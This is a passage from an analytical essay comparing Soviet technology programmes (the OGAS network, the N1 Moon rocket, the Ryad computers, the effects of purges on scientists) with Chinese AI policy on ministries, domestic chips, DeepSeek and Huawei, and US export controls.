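Factory managers had similar worries. According to a text on Soviet factory computing that the CIA later released, managers were likely to resist closely linked systems because these left "little room for error or obfuscation". For example, a manager who hid spare materials to help meet the next year's target would not want Moscow to find out about them.

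*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) puts more weight on unregulated competition between agencies. ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet, grew out of state funding and collaboration between researchers, while Soviet ministries fought over money and territory like rival firms. Peters argues that the Soviet state was too disorderly to build a network, rather than too rigidly hierarchical, because officials answered to several authorities with conflicting demands, which left them room to pursue their own interests.

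These explanations overlap, but if Gerovitch is right, even an orderly, well-supervised bureaucracy would have resisted, because the network would still have taken power from its officials. On Peters's account, a leader who firmly settled disputes between the agencies could have had the network built.

The army's behaviour supports Peters's explanation. In the mid-1960s a group of economists asked the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian users. According to Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds, the officers replied that they got all the money they asked for and the economists got nothing, so if the two groups cooperated, neither would get any. The officers had no power over economic planning to lose. Garbuzov's opposition also looks like rivalry, if the rumour is true. Factory managers' resistance fits Gerovitch's explanation better.

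Ministry officials welcomed their own computer systems, which gave them more control over their factories. They objected when somebody else would control the machines and see the data.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both explanations can be true. Suppose each of 40 ministries gains 1 point for every other ministry that opens its records to the network, and loses 10 points by opening its own. If all 40 join, each is 29 points better off (39 − 10). But a ministry that stays out while the rest join gains 39, and staying out is 10 points better whatever the others do, so none joins. The 10 points represent the power that, in Gerovitch's explanation, officials lose by joining. In Peters's explanation, the problem is that nobody would penalise them by more than 10 points for staying out.

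A dictator is well placed to impose such a penalty, but first he has to know who is disobeying. That can be hard to tell, because a minister who has spent heavily on computers that can't exchange data with anyone else's can truthfully say he is carrying out the Party's policy on computers.

The politics may also have spared the Soviet Union an expensive disappointment. *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters, 2009) blames the failure partly on infighting and partly on a design that was far too broad. OGAS could have moved figures faster, but it would not have made managers report them honestly. A smaller network with a modest purpose would have been more likely to succeed, but Soviet reformers wanted to transform the economy, so they rarely asked for one.

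### Was the technology good enough?

Soviet computers may have been too few and too poor for any network, in which case the quarrels made little difference. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) reports that a census in January 1970 found about 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, compared with 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States. OGAS needed more than 20,000 centres, so even one computer per centre would have required almost four times as many as the country had. The best Soviet model, the BESM-6, was capable, but factories made only about 350 of them in 20 years.

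Peters tells Gershon that technological backwardness was not the reason for the failure. This claim is too strong for OGAS as Glushkov designed it. Nobody could have completed a system on that scale in the 1960s, even if the finance minister had supported it.

The military networks are the best evidence that a smaller system was possible. In March 1961 an experimental missile-defence system in Kazakhstan used computers connected to distant radars to guide an interceptor to an incoming warhead. The Soviet armed forces later built computer networks for air defence and for tracking objects in space. Aeroflot, the state airline, introduced a computerised booking system in the early 1970s, which shows that civilian networks were possible too.

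Each of these systems had a narrow purpose and essentially one owner. This supports the view that Soviet engineers could connect computers over long distances, and that the difficulty lay in connecting the computers of different agencies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the armed forces also got the best machines and first claim on parts, and guiding missiles is a different task from handling the accounts of thousands of factories. But a network of a dozen civilian centres would have been well within Soviet abilities. The shortage of computers explains why OGAS could not be large, but agency rivalry better explains why the country didn't build even a small national network.

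### How the CIA misread the plans

American intelligence analysts worried about the network even as Soviet officials were blocking it. In October 1961 Soviet scientists published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the new Party programme promised to use computers throughout the economy. The CIA created a special branch to study the threat. Gerovitch finds that its analysts apparently mistook scientists' enthusiasm for government policy.

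John Ford, who led the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on 15 October 1962 at the defence secretary's house. News that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba interrupted him, but officials asked him for more even during the crisis. On 20 October Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote that "we are finished" if America continued to neglect cybernetics, and that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have industries run by self-teaching computers.

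The President asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts look into it. The economist Kenneth Arrow told the White House that American companies together were already doing at least as much mathematical planning as the Soviets. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also worked with the panel, recalled that it dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

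In 1964 the CIA's analysts reported that architects were drawing up plans for the system's headquarters on a site already chosen in Moscow. In 1965 they expected regional computer centres to be connected by 1967, and in 1966 they identified 350 centres that might become part of the network.

The government founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow in 1963 to develop computerised management of the economy, and the institute was supposed to work out the national system. But it was crowded into a few rooms, and its own building was not ready until the mid-1970s. It had no computer until 1967, when it received a slow and unreliable Ural-14B that it had to install in a local secondary school. Its first network connected this computer to a better one in Leningrad. The institute soon gave up the national system and turned to mathematical models.

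In 1949 the CIA underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb project, which was secret and had a powerful patron. In the 1960s it made the opposite mistake, overestimating a much-publicised project whose supporters could not get office space. A scientist who needs money has a strong incentive to describe his plan as though the government had already adopted it. The CIA would have judged the project more accurately by looking at budgets, buildings and delivered machines.

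### The Moon rocket

The N1 was the giant rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon. Unlike OGAS, it had the Soviet leadership's approval and reached the launch pad. Its troubles began with a quarrel between two engineers. Sergei Korolev ran the design bureau that had launched the first satellite and the first man in space. Valentin Glushko, no relation to Glushkov, ran the bureau that had made the main engines for both flights.

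Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, an efficient combination that is fairly safe to handle. Glushko wanted propellants that ignite on contact and can be stored at ordinary temperatures but are extremely poisonous. One reason was that combustion in large kerosene engines could become violently unstable, and his bureau had struggled to control it. The quarrel was also personal. The secret police had arrested both men in 1938, and Korolev reportedly believed that Glushko had given evidence against him.

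Neither man would back down, and their superiors did not force a settlement. Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were good but fairly small, so the N1 needed 30 of them in its first stage. The American Saturn V had much larger engines and needed five.

Glushko supplied engines to another ambitious designer, Vladimir Chelomei, who had hired Khrushchev's son. In August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had committed the United States to a Moon landing, the Soviet leadership approved one too. It assigned the landing to Korolev and a flight around the Moon to Chelomei. The country now had two lunar programmes that used different rockets and spacecraft and competed for the same money and engineers. Chelomei also designed a rival to the N1, using Glushko's engines. Khrushchev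 fell from power two months after the decision, so Chelomei lost his protector and the new leadership divided up the work again. Korolev died in January 1966.

The programme was so short of time and money that its managers did without a stand for firing the complete first stage. The early engines could be fired only once, so engineers tested a few from each batch and assumed that the rest would work. They could find out how 30 engines behaved together only by launching the rocket.

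All four launches failed during the first stage's flight:

- In February 1969 a fire broke out near the engines and the control system shut them all down after about 70 seconds.
- In July 1969, less than three weeks before the American landing, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad.
- In June 1971 it began to spin out of control less than a minute after lift-off.
- In November 1972 it flew for about 107 seconds and exploded shortly before the first stage had finished its work.

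The N1's last flight was by far its best, and Kuznetsov had developed better engines that could be tested before use. Two more rockets were close to ready in May 1974, when the leadership dismissed Korolev's successor, Vasily Mishin, combined his bureau with Glushko's and put Glushko in charge. Glushko stopped work on the N1 almost immediately, and the government formally cancelled it in 1976.

Kuznetsov quietly kept dozens of the newer engines in storage. An American company bought some of them in the 1990s, and modified versions helped to launch the Antares rocket in 2013. Glushko's next big rocket, Energia, had boosters that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. By then his bureau had learned to build large engines of that kind, so his refusal to build them for Korolev in the early 1960s looks damaging, though he might not have been able to finish them in time.

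Rivalry only partly explains why the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon. Even a united programme would have started late, with much less money than the American one, and would probably have lost. Once American astronauts had landed, Soviet leaders had less reason to fund a landing of their own. Agency rivalry better explains the division of resources, the choice of an inexperienced engine-maker and the decision to stop when the rocket was starting to work. The N1 therefore only partly meets the definition of a derailed programme.

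Competition between design bureaus often served the Soviet Union well in missile development, because several bureaus produced designs and the armed forces could buy the better ones. But a Moon rocket cost so much that the country could barely afford to develop one properly. If a working rocket needs 10 billion roubles and the government divides 12 billion equally between two projects, each gets 6 billion and neither can finish. Beria never faced this problem with the first bomb, because one committee controlled the money and backed one proven design.

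### Ministries and provinces in Chinese AI

Conflict between Chinese ministries is harder to document, because no Chinese insider comparable to Glushkov has yet been free to publish memoirs. Matt Sheehan's warning that outsiders can barely see the turf wars applies to everything that follows.

The drafting of the 2023 rules on generative AI is one of the better clues to rivalry between Chinese agencies. The internet regulator, the CAC, published the strict first draft alone in April, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the milder final version three months later. The most likely explanation is that agencies that wanted the industry to grow bargained with the CAC, whose main concern was control. If so, the result was much better than the one Glushkov got, because the conflict lasted about three months and ended in a compromise that the companies could accept.

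The agencies also seem to have some overlap in their work on technical standards. A national committee under the CAC's direction writes AI security standards, and the industry ministry, MIIT, set up its own AI standards committee at the end of 2024. Two committees can divide the work sensibly, but each also gives its parent agency influence over what companies must do. None of this shows that one agency has blocked another's AI project for years, as happened in the Soviet Union.

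There is better evidence of duplication among provinces. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi complained that whenever officials proposed new projects they named the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power and electric vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop those industries. The following month an official of the NDRC, the planning agency, promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI.

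Provincial officials have good reasons to copy each other. Their careers depend partly on local growth and on visible loyalty to national priorities, and building a data centre helps with both, even if it later stands idle. An official who leaves AI to a neighbouring province has no project to show inspectors from Beijing, even though his restraint may serve the country.

The resulting waste of compute resembles the waste in the Moon programme. Ten cities with 2,000 advanced processors each cannot easily train a model that one site with 20,000 could, because their chips are too far apart. Several Chinese companies also make AI processors that work with different software, so two data centres joined by cable may still be unable to share a job. The Soviet Union had a more severe version of this problem with the incompatible ministry systems it built instead of OGAS.

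The damage to frontier AI is probably limited. Alibaba and the other leading companies choose their own sites and build or rent their own large clusters, so most of the waste falls on local budgets. The waste hurts the companies mainly when a provincial showpiece takes scarce chips that a laboratory could have used. Competition between local governments also has advantages. A start-up that one city turns away can try another, and provincial rivalry helped China build its electric-car industry, partly through the same behaviour that Xi complained about.

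### What the 2023 reorganisation changed

When the Party created its Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, it also cut back the science ministry, MOST. The ministry handed agricultural research policy to the agriculture ministry and its work on high-technology industry and science parks to MIIT. A new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's planning for the digital economy. The aim was for the commission, which stood above the ministries, to set strategy and for the ministry closest to each field to carry it out.

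On paper, this addresses the weakness Peters found in the Soviet system. Zhou's commission could settle disputes because its members outranked the people arguing, and Ding Xuexiang, who heads the new commission, outranks every minister. If the new commission really oversees the EUV project, it has brought companies and state institutes together on a problem that no single ministry could have handled.

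For AI in general, there is little evidence that rivalry has fallen. The commission is so secretive that outsiders cannot count the disputes it has settled. The NDRC's informal job of coordinating AI policy suggests that the leadership thought it needed another body to settle disputes, and MIIT created its standards committee more than a year after the reorganisation. Xi was still warning against disorderly expansion of computing in October 2026, but that is not a fair test of the commission, which was never meant to run provincial budgets.

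China's national computing network will provide a better test. It is due by 2028 and, like OGAS, requires separate authorities to connect their machines and follow common rules. The state has far more computers to connect than Glushkov had, and officials have less to lose by joining, because the network would mostly share out computing power instead of taking over their decisions. They still have something to lose, because a working network would show Beijing how much of each city's capacity was in use. If by 2028 the provinces have connected their centres on paper but still decide separately who may use them, the reorganisation will not have ended the kind of rivalry that defeated OGAS.

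## Technology choices imposed from above

The Soviet leadership tried to fix one of the problems that had hampered Glushkov's network, which was that many Soviet computers could not run each other's programs. It chose a single family of machines for most of the Soviet bloc and had its engineers model them on a family that the American company IBM had announced in 1964. Some Soviet computer designers came to see this as a tragedy for their field, and others defended it for the rest of their lives. They disagreed about whether rulers choose the wrong technology and whether they can correct the mistake, and the same questions arise over Beijing's orders to use Chinese AI chips.

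### Three candidates for one computer

In the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, and more than 30 plants were making them, all without common standards. These figures come from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Viktor Przhijalkovsky, who helped design the copies of IBM's machines and later ran the project.

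IBM's System/360 was a range of small and large computers that could all run the same programs, so a customer could move to a bigger one without rewriting anything. IBM published its standards in detail, which made the system easy to clone. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* gives the example of Amdahl, an American company that sold cheaper equivalents. ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany made similar machines under licence from another American company, RCA.

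The Soviet state plan for 1966 called for a family of compatible computers with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second. The family became known as Ryad ("row") and later as the Unified System. The ministry in charge could develop a Soviet design, copy IBM's or work with a European company.

The best domestic candidate was the Ural family, designed by Bashir Rameev in the provincial city of Penza. Malinovsky (2010) writes in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* that Rameev's team described a family of compatible computers 18 months before IBM published anything similar. Malinovsky, who worked at Glushkov's institute in Kyiv, thinks the Urals would have made an advanced national family if they had been rebuilt with integrated circuits. Przhijalkovsky is less impressed, writing that the models were only partly compatible and that the fastest managed 100,000 operations a second, a tenth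 of what the plan required.

Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, had the first chance to lead the project. His institute produced a report of about 50 pages in 1966, but the ministry was dissatisfied with it. Lebedev doubted that large and small computers needed to share programs, because he expected them to solve different problems.

In January 1967 a joint commission of scientists and officials recommended IBM's design. Malinovsky names Glushkov as the only opponent. That October, Glushkov and Rameev warned the Radio Industry Ministry that it would be building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s.

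Rameev and Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister, tried again in 1969 with ICL's System 4. ICL wanted an ally against IBM, so it offered full documentation, training for Soviet programmers and joint work on the next generation of computers. IBM could offer nothing comparable, because the United States banned computer sales to the Soviet Union.

The minister, Valery Kalmykov, decided between IBM and ICL at a meeting in December 1969, where Rameev took notes. Sulim estimated that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years of work. Przhijalkovsky replied that changing course would waste thousands of finished designs and delay the work by 12 to 18 months. A planning official favoured ICL but warned of trouble with East Germany, which had already gone far with its own IBM copy. Kalmykov chose IBM, and Sulim and Rameev gave up their posts.

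Kalmykov rejected the advice of Lebedev, Rameev and Glushkov, probably the three most distinguished computer designers in the country, but many of the engineers who had to build the machines agreed with him. These engineers also stood to lose two years of work if he changed his mind.

### What the copies delivered

The main reason for copying IBM was software. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who headed the 1967 commission, reported in 1969 that the Soviet stock of programs was roughly where the American one had been in 1960. Vladimir Levin, who led the preliminary design, argues in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that a purely Soviet design would have been an abstraction, because nobody in the country was seriously trying to create a complete operating system. IBM's programs already worked, and translated IBM manuals were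 on sale in Soviet bookshops.

Levin also thinks Malinovsky exaggerates the importance of the choice between IBM and ICL, because their machines were similar. The later history of IBM's rivals supports Levin. RCA left the computer business in 1971, and ICL replaced System 4 with a new range a few years later. If Moscow had picked ICL, it might have spent the 1970s maintaining a design that its inventors had dropped.

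The first Unified System computer passed its tests in 1971. By the end of 1973, the Soviet Union and its partners had six models, 99 types of supporting equipment and more than four million instructions of system software. About 70 factories took part. The machines could run IBM's programs, and Levin argues that a common standard let the participating countries develop disk drives, tape units and software in parallel.

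Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, also admits serious faults. The computers were not reliable enough, the organisations coordinated badly, and the fastest models came late. Multi-user terminal systems became common only in 1985–1987, just as personal computers were making them outdated. Przhijalkovsky adds that the project's leaders let military inspectors control the final designs of all Soviet models. This made the computers heavier and more expensive, although the armed forces bought no more than a fifth of them.

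Rameev later compared the machines still in use at the start of 1989 with the IBM models closest to them in nominal speed. His figures, which Malinovsky reproduces, imply that the Soviet bloc started production a little over five years after IBM on average, weighted by the number of each model in use. The lag ranged from one year to nine. The most common model, which made up a quarter of the country's general-purpose computers, matched an IBM machine of 1965. Rameev estimated that breakdowns and idle time cost about 500 million roubles in 1989 alone.

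American observers saw the same weakness. *Time* reported that the top Ryad model, which had not yet entered service, would perform 1.5 million operations a second, compared with up to 12 million for an American Cyber 76. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) had the subtitle "Little Prospect for Catching Up".

Copying was not the only possible cause of this lag, because Soviet factories made poor components that would have slowed any design. Lebedev's institute continued to develop its own computers for the armed forces, but the first of its Elbrus series was ready only around 1980, after years of delay. That delay is evidence against Malinovsky's belief that domestic designs would have kept the country near the frontier.

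Copying IBM's computers made it almost impossible for the Soviet Union to catch up, because its engineers could not begin until IBM had finished. It also meant that the country tried fewer ideas. In the West, companies that cloned IBM's computers risked their own money, while others, such as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), sold quite different machines. When DEC's small computers succeeded, Soviet engineers copied those too.

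The choice was also hard to reverse because, within a few years, six governments and dozens of factories had built their plans around it. On the evidence, copying IBM was a defensible response to the software shortage of 1969, and the larger mistake was leaving so little room for alternatives.

### START and the 863 programme

In the 1980s the Soviet Union and China responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason by logic. The Soviet Union set up START, a temporary team, in 1985 to develop such computers. Krayneva (2023) describes it as a new way of organising research under Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Researchers in Novosibirsk, Moscow and Tallinn had three years and considerable freedom. They built a 32-bit processor called Kronos, a parallel computer called MARS-M and several experimental programs.

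Soviet industry adopted little of START's work. In *The START Project* (2011), Alexander Marchuk, one of the project's leaders, blames the country's economic and political crisis. The crisis was real, but the decision of 1969 probably contributed, because a factory that made copies of IBM or DEC machines had no reason to adopt a processor that could not run its customers' programs. START ended in 1988, and its researchers helped to found an informatics institute in Novosibirsk in 1990. The project produced good prototypes and trained people well, so it is a poor example of political interference in research, but it does show that an earlier choice can leave a new design without a manufacturer.

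China's response had a better outcome. In March 1986 Deng Xiaoping approved the 863 programme, which four senior scientists had proposed to keep China from falling further behind in advanced technology. One of its themes was intelligent computers, and its planners at first expected to follow Japan.

By about 1990 the Japanese approach looked unpromising. Specialised logic machines were expensive and had little software, and rapidly improving ordinary processors were overtaking them. The Chinese experts, including the computer scientist Li Guojie, abandoned the idea of building a Japanese-style machine and turned to general-purpose parallel computers. These used commercially available processors and ran Unix, an operating system with plenty of existing programs. Li led a new research centre, which finished its first such computer, Dawning One, in 1993. Sugon, the company that grew out of this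 work, became one of China's main supercomputer makers.

Three circumstances made it easier for the Chinese experts to change course. Deng had approved a field of research and left the choice of machine to committees of scientists, who could change that choice without admitting that a leader had been wrong. They had spent little and built no factories. Japan was also paying to test the idea, and its results were public. Kalmykov had none of these advantages in December 1969. Still, one success is not enough to prove that committees of experts generally correct mistakes.

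### Beijing's orders on chips

The Soviet ministry gave up its own designs to get foreign software. Beijing is asking companies to do the reverse, giving up the best foreign chips, along with much of the software written for them, so that nobody abroad can cut off the supply. It has done so through a series of instructions, most of them unpublished:

- In August 2025, Washington agreed to license sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia processor, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid it. The industry ministry (MIIT) wanted Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they had not bought Chinese chips, according to Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. In September the internet regulator (CAC) reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D.
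- In November 2025, Reuters reported guidance that barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove such chips or cancel their orders, and officials would judge more advanced ones case by case. Reuters's sources did not know whether the guidance covered the whole country.
- In January 2026, a month after Washington agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200, Beijing told some companies to halt their orders. It reportedly approved some purchases later that month, but few chips had arrived by the summer.
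- The two-trillion-yuan plan for data centres, reported in June 2026, would require local suppliers to provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips.

Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the November guidance could reach far beyond those the government owns, but it is not a general ban. In a June 2026 Bloomberg survey reported by The Business Times, Chinese technology executives said 30 per cent of their spending on AI processors went to domestic chips, and they expected that share to be 46 per cent over the next year. Morgan Stanley, cited in the same article, estimates that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips will rise from 42 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent by the end of the decade.

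Beijing has also avoided Kalmykov's mistake of picking one machine. A company that cannot use Nvidia can buy from Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Hygon and others, and Alibaba designs its own chips. If one supplier fails, the rest can continue. However, laboratories must adapt their programs to several kinds of chip, whereas American developers can mostly rely on Nvidia's.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

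A chip may be good enough for one stage of building or running an AI model but not for another. In pre-training, a developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, using thousands of chips at once. Post-training then adjusts the model, for example to follow instructions or reason better. Inference is running the model to answer users, which a few chips can do independently.

Pre-training is the hardest stage because the chips must constantly exchange results, and a fault in one can stop them all. If each chip breaks down once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every four and a half hours. If the chips fail three times as often, the cluster will have a failure about every hour and a half, and engineers may spend more time restarting the training than advancing it.

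DeepSeek seems to have run into this problem in 2025. In August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model. Attempts to train R1's successor on them kept failing, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and a release planned for May slipped. The report attributes the delay partly to slow data preparation as well. DeepSeek has not confirmed the account.

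This is the best evidence so far that official pressure over chips has held back a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek lost only some months because it could return to Nvidia, and there is no sign that anyone punished it for doing so.

Huawei's chips have since been used for more of the work. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei claimed that its processors had been used for part of the training of a smaller version, V4-Flash (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). In June, the Shenzhen city government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Neither claim concerns the pre-training of a flagship model, and Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine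 DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*) noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

Software is a large part of the difficulty. Developers have used Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, for almost two decades, and most of their tools depend on it. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek published tools that let programmers use Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, with commands they already know. Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices by October, according to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The Exame article also cautions that DeepSeek measured one tool's performance on a hand-tuned experimental set-up. Good results from such a test do not prove that the chips can train a whole model.

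DeepSeek's next model, V5, should show whether Huawei's Ascend chips are ready to train a major model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited several people in the industry. V5 would be the company's first major model pre-trained on Ascend, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The training version of the chip has 144 gigabytes of fast memory and a memory bandwidth of four terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second, so the two are close on paper, at least in memory.

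Accounts differ on how far the work has got. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expected full training on the chips in 2027, while a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times later in November said it was already under way. All of these claims come from unnamed sources.

Inference is going better. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model to large numbers of users on Ascend chips. Each chip earns 118 yuan (about $18) an hour at off-peak prices, according to company figures cited in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The figures are not independent, but a service used by the public is harder to fake than a laboratory result. Running inference on Ascend chips also frees Nvidia chips for training.

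### What Washington did

American export controls have caused much of the damage to China's AI programme that one might blame on Beijing's orders. The limits on chipmaking equipment, for example, reduce Huawei's output. The company planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than its customers wanted.

For several years the laboratories got around the shortage by renting Nvidia processors in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia and Indonesia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and describes the policy that replaced it as a significant shift.

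The change came in November 2026, after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, had arranged for advanced chips worth billions of dollars to reach China. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

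Without a licence, a Chinese laboratory can rent chips with up to 12 million points of "total processing performance" in one place, and linked data centres count as one. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 was based, on 2,048 processors of about the same speed, so the limit is little more than a third of what DeepSeek used.

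Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said this rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The same article reports little effect on companies that build products with existing models, because few of them train their own.

Chinese laboratories were short of compute before the rule. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an updated model. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages had helped to slow the release of new models several times in the past year.

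Beijing is to blame for the chip shortage to the extent that it stopped Chinese companies from buying chips they wanted and Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. Those chips were the H20 for part of 2025 and the H200 in 2026. Washington did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so Beijing is not to blame for the lack of those. Washington's licence terms may also have deterred some H200 buyers. The H200 purchases that Beijing stopped might have eased the shortage considerably, but no reliable public figure shows by how much.

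### Paying now to be safe later

The best defence of Beijing's orders is that they insure laboratories against losing access to foreign chips. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that switching to Chinese chips delays a laboratory by four months. If Washington later cuts off foreign chips, a laboratory that has switched loses another two months, while one that has not loses twelve. Switching then reduces the expected delay if the chance of a cut-off is above 40 per cent. After November 2026, nobody in Beijing is likely to think the chance was small.

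Without a government order, a laboratory might not adopt Chinese chips as insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Someone has to find the faults in a new chip and write the missing software, and every laboratory would prefer that its rivals did it first. Government pressure can overcome that reluctance, and DeepSeek's published tools now help other Chinese developers. Sales also give Huawei and its competitors money to improve their next chips.

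But Chinese companies could also have protected themselves by buying more Nvidia chips while they were for sale, as High-Flyer did before the 2022 controls. The November rule does not switch off H200s already in China. If a laboratory with a stockpile would lose six months in a cut-off and no time before it, and the other numbers are unchanged, buying is better than switching unless a cut-off is certain.

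But a stockpile loses value as newer chips appear, and it does nothing for Huawei. Chinese officials also say they fear that foreign chips could contain hidden means of control, and if they do, a stockpile would offer no protection. On these assumptions, the strongest policy would have been to let laboratories train on H200s while state-funded data centres created demand for Chinese chips. Beijing's case-by-case approvals left room for something like this, but the tiny number of H200 deliveries suggests that Beijing made little use of the option.

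The orders also gave limited protection. Most leading laboratories continued to train their main models on Nvidia chips, often in rented data centres abroad, until Washington's rule threatened that arrangement. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter American restrictions could make Chinese companies take domestic chips more seriously, but that results will take a while. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

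In 2025 DeepSeek could undo a bad choice of chip by going back to Nvidia. If V5 fails on Huawei's Ascend chips, switching back will be much harder, mainly because of US export controls.

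## Purges, persecution and travel bans on scientists

A laboratory that loses one kind of chip can sometimes adapt its programs to another, but experienced researchers are harder to replace because much of what they know is not written down. Yet the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear weapons under regimes that had jailed and killed scientists, and their leaders protected only some of the people the work depended on. A programme can evidently survive some repression, but how much seems to depend on whether anyone is left to take over the work and whether new people still want to join.

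### What Nazi Germany lost

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) used these dismissals to measure what a country loses when it drives out its scientists. He compared departments that lost many people with departments that lost few. Göttingen's mathematics department, among the best in the world, lost more than half of its professors, while some other universities lost no mathematicians.

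The Nazi government dismissed scientists for their ancestry and politics rather than the quality of their research, so a department's losses had little to do with whether it was already in decline. Comparing departments that lost scientists with those that did not is therefore close to an experiment. Waldinger made a similar comparison for buildings and equipment, using the Allied bombing that wrecked some departments and missed others.

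Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost more scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

The damage lasted because departments could not attract equally good replacements. Waldinger found that losing a star scientist did much more harm than losing an average one, because stars attract other successful people to a department. In earlier work on the same dismissals, he found no sign that those who stayed became less productive after good colleagues left. This evidence suggests that a purge does most of its harm through the loss of the scientists who leave and of the recruits a department can no longer attract.

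These estimates compare German departments with each other, so they miss any harm that all of them suffered, such as isolation from foreign science. They also come from a time when research needed less equipment. Equipment probably matters more to a modern AI laboratory than it did to a chemistry department in 1935, because AI research depends on compute much as particle physics depends on accelerators.

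A country that expels scientists may also strengthen its rivals. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, and ten years later he was leading the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos.

### The Kharkiv physics institute

In the mid-1930s the Ukrainian Physics and Technology Institute in Kharkiv was one of the best places in Europe to do physics. Lev Landau ran its theory group, and Lev Shubnikov ran the first low-temperature laboratory in the Soviet Union. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine credits Shubnikov's group with several breakthroughs between 1934 and 1937, mostly on superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when very cold. Alexander Weissberg came to Kharkiv in 1931 and went back to Vienna that summer to hire more foreign experimentalists, according to Shifman's *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World"* (2015).

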